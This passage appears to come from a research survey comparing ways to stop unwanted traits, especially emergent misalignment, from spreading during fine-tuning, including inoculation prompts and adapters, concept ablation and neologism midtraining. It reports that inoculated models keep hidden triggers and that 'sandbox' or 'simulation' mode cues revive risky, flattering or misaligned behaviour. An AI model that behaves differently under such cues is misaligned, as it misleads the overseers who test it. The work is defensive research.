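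Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead projects out the directions that represent the unwanted concept during training, so the model has to fit the data without them. Developers remove the projection afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) explains that researchers find these directions by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and extracting either the main directions of change or the autoencoder latents involved. A person or another model then picks those that match the concept, much as in SHIFT. Like any projection, this can damage a wanted trait that shares a direction with the unwanted concept.

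*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a set of directions already present in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. Projecting these directions out throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, which is good evidence that they cause the behaviour. However, the experiment used only one model, and these rates measure only the unwanted trait, so a method that stopped the model from generalizing anything would also reduce misalignment to 0%.

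### Adapters that supply the trait

Riché and colleagues propose a third way to supply the unwanted trait, which is to train it into a removable part. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. If a layer normally computes Wx, then with an adapter it computes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices with few entries. An inoculation adapter works in three steps:

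1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data, so that the layer computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x and only A₂ and B₂ change.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

A gated version learns how strongly to apply each component of the first adapter to each word or word fragment. A complementary version applies the second adapter less wherever it applies the first more.

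These adapters are hard to classify as either behavioural or mechanism-level. They require access to the weights and work inside the network, but nobody learns how the network represents the trait, so they count as behavioural, like invariance penalties. The first adapter's effect depends on what it was trained on. When Riché and colleagues replaced it with random weights of the same overall size, the result was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less.

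### A comparison on nine tasks

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues compared the adapters with prompting, steering, CAFT and KL regularization, which penalizes a model for departing from its original outputs on neutral text. They used nine tasks and five model families.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
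| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, base model | Capital letters | Flattering agreement with the user |

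Both traits in each pair can spread to new situations, so a method can't succeed simply by preventing generalization. The researchers had other language models, or in some cases fixed rules, score the answers to unfamiliar questions. They then put the scores for each task on a common scale:

D = (d − d₀) / (d_clean − d₀)

U = (u − u₀) / (u_mixed − u₀)

Here d and u are the scores for the wanted and unwanted traits, and d₀ and u₀ are those scores before fine-tuning. The score d_clean is the value of d after training on a version of the data without the unwanted trait, and u_mixed is the value of u after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data. Values of D and U below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. A perfect method would have D = 1 and U = 0. If the wanted trait is answering in French, and a model does so 0% of the time before fine-tuning, 90% after training on the clean data and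 72% after training with some method, that method's D is 0.8.

On average across the nine tasks, methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait usually kept less of the wanted one. Among the four existing methods, prompting and steering had the best trade-offs, and KL regularization did worst overall. All four fell short of the trade-off curve formed by the three kinds of adapter. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one.

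The size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the averages are wide and results varied considerably between tasks. It also depends on the choice of tasks. Riché and colleagues included three in which prompts could not elicit the unwanted trait and three in which prompting left unintended triggers. They also proposed the winning method and wrote their own versions of the competing ones. However, they favoured some competing methods by using the best of three wordings for prompting and steering in the four emergent-misalignment tasks, and the best of three strengths for KL regularization in every task. They did no such selection for the plain adapter.

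The comparison is useful because some of the methods started from the same information. Riché and colleagues made the steering vectors from the same sentences they used as inoculation prompts, expanding them into contrasting prompts and test questions. Finding the trait's direction gave no clear advantage on average over using the sentences as prompts. CAFT also drew on the same information as the inoculation adapters. To find its directions, the researchers compared the model's activations with and without the trained adapter, then had a language model judge which directions matched the unwanted concept. Using the adapter directly worked better on average than interpreting it and removing what it represented. This may be due more to their version of CAFT, which removed at most five directions at each of three layers, than to the approach in general.

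The adapters had more information about the unwanted trait than the prompts did. Each adapter learned from about 5,000 examples of the trait, or 48,096 for the cipher, while a prompt is a sentence or a short paragraph. Adapters trained on other text worked about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions, so the examples need not resemble the task. A prompt that contains some of those examples might be a fairer comparison. In one of Wichers and colleagues' coding tests, a single example of the unwanted behaviour was among the best inoculation prompts.

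### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

Inoculation prompting should fail when the model can't or won't do what the prompt requests, and three of the nine tasks tested this. In the first, the training answers were in French but written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". The model could not write in this cipher on request. In the second, the model had been trained to refuse to write hate speech. In the third, the model had not been trained to follow instructions and did so unreliably.

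Prompting was among the weakest methods on these tasks, and CAFT was slightly better. Steering worked for the cipher and for hate speech, but not for flattery in the base model. The adapters suppressed the unwanted trait in all three tasks, although only partly in the base model. On the cipher task, the adapters produced models that answered in ordinary French and did not reliably learn to encode it, even though all the French in the training answers was encoded.

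The success of steering here is the best evidence in the comparison that access to activations can help. A prompt that barely changes what a model writes may still shift its activations slightly, and researchers can multiply that shift. The usual steering procedure keeps only pairs of answers in which one clearly shows the trait and the other doesn't. That would have left no pairs on these tasks, so Riché and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest differences instead. But the adapters did at least as well without anyone identifying a direction, so these tasks required a stronger way to supply the trait than a prompt, which need not involve understanding the mechanism.

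### Triggers left behind

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may learn to show the unwanted trait only when something resembles that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models looked well behaved on standard questions but became misaligned again under certain system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. Harmless instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt, or instructions with the opposite meaning, could have this effect.

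The problem was smaller when the model had written its own training answers. In one test with the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect when it had trained on its own answers. Using self-written answers did not work for every model. Including the reasoning behind the answers in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

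Diluting the bad examples, which resembles rebalancing, also leaves triggers for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of code. The misaligned behaviour had come to depend on a cue that the standard questions lacked.

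Developers discard an inoculation adapter before using the model, so a prompt can't reproduce its effect as easily as it can an inoculation prompt's. Riché and colleagues looked for triggers using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or referred to the subject of the training data. They found many triggers after inoculation prompting, none added by the plain adapter, a few weak ones with the gated adapter and several clear ones with the complementary adapter. An automated search found none for the plain and gated adapters, though the researchers regard this as weak evidence. After every method, direct requests for the unwanted trait could still produce it. Changing how the prompting is done may also help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that stratified inoculation prompting narrows the triggers and preserves wanted traits.

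### A context with an invented name

Tying the unwanted behaviour to a word that never occurs in ordinary prompts might avoid accidental triggers. The model has to learn the word's meaning first, because an unknown word would not make bad behaviour less surprising. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this meaning during midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. They added a new symbol to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly in the context named by that symbol and normally everywhere else. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that context, and tested it without the symbol.

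The midtrained model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no midtraining. Misalignment on other kinds of questions was 17%, compared with 41%. The midtrained model still learned harmless features of the same data, such as writing in German or in Shakespearean prose. But ordinary inoculation prompting led to risky advice less often and to better learning of the harmless styles, with about the same amount of misalignment on other kinds of questions. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its own answers, midtraining gave more consistent results than prompting when risky advice was the only task. Prompting did better when the model also had to follow formatting instructions.

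The method was also hard to tune. It worked inconsistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Increasing the midtraining documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) made misalignment worse. The behaviour also appeared without the invented name. Just telling the model that it was in "sandbox", "simulation" or "quarantine" mode raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to between 38% and 51%.

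### Predicting which prompts bring a trait back

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that prompts were more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity of wording predicted this less completely, so activations carry information about which prompts act as triggers that the wording alone does not show.

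A developer who already has a list of suspicious prompts can run them and read the answers. The activations are more useful when the behaviour appears in only a small share of answers, or when there are too many prompts to test each one repeatedly. The developer could then run each prompt once and use the activations to rank the prompts and decide which to test first.
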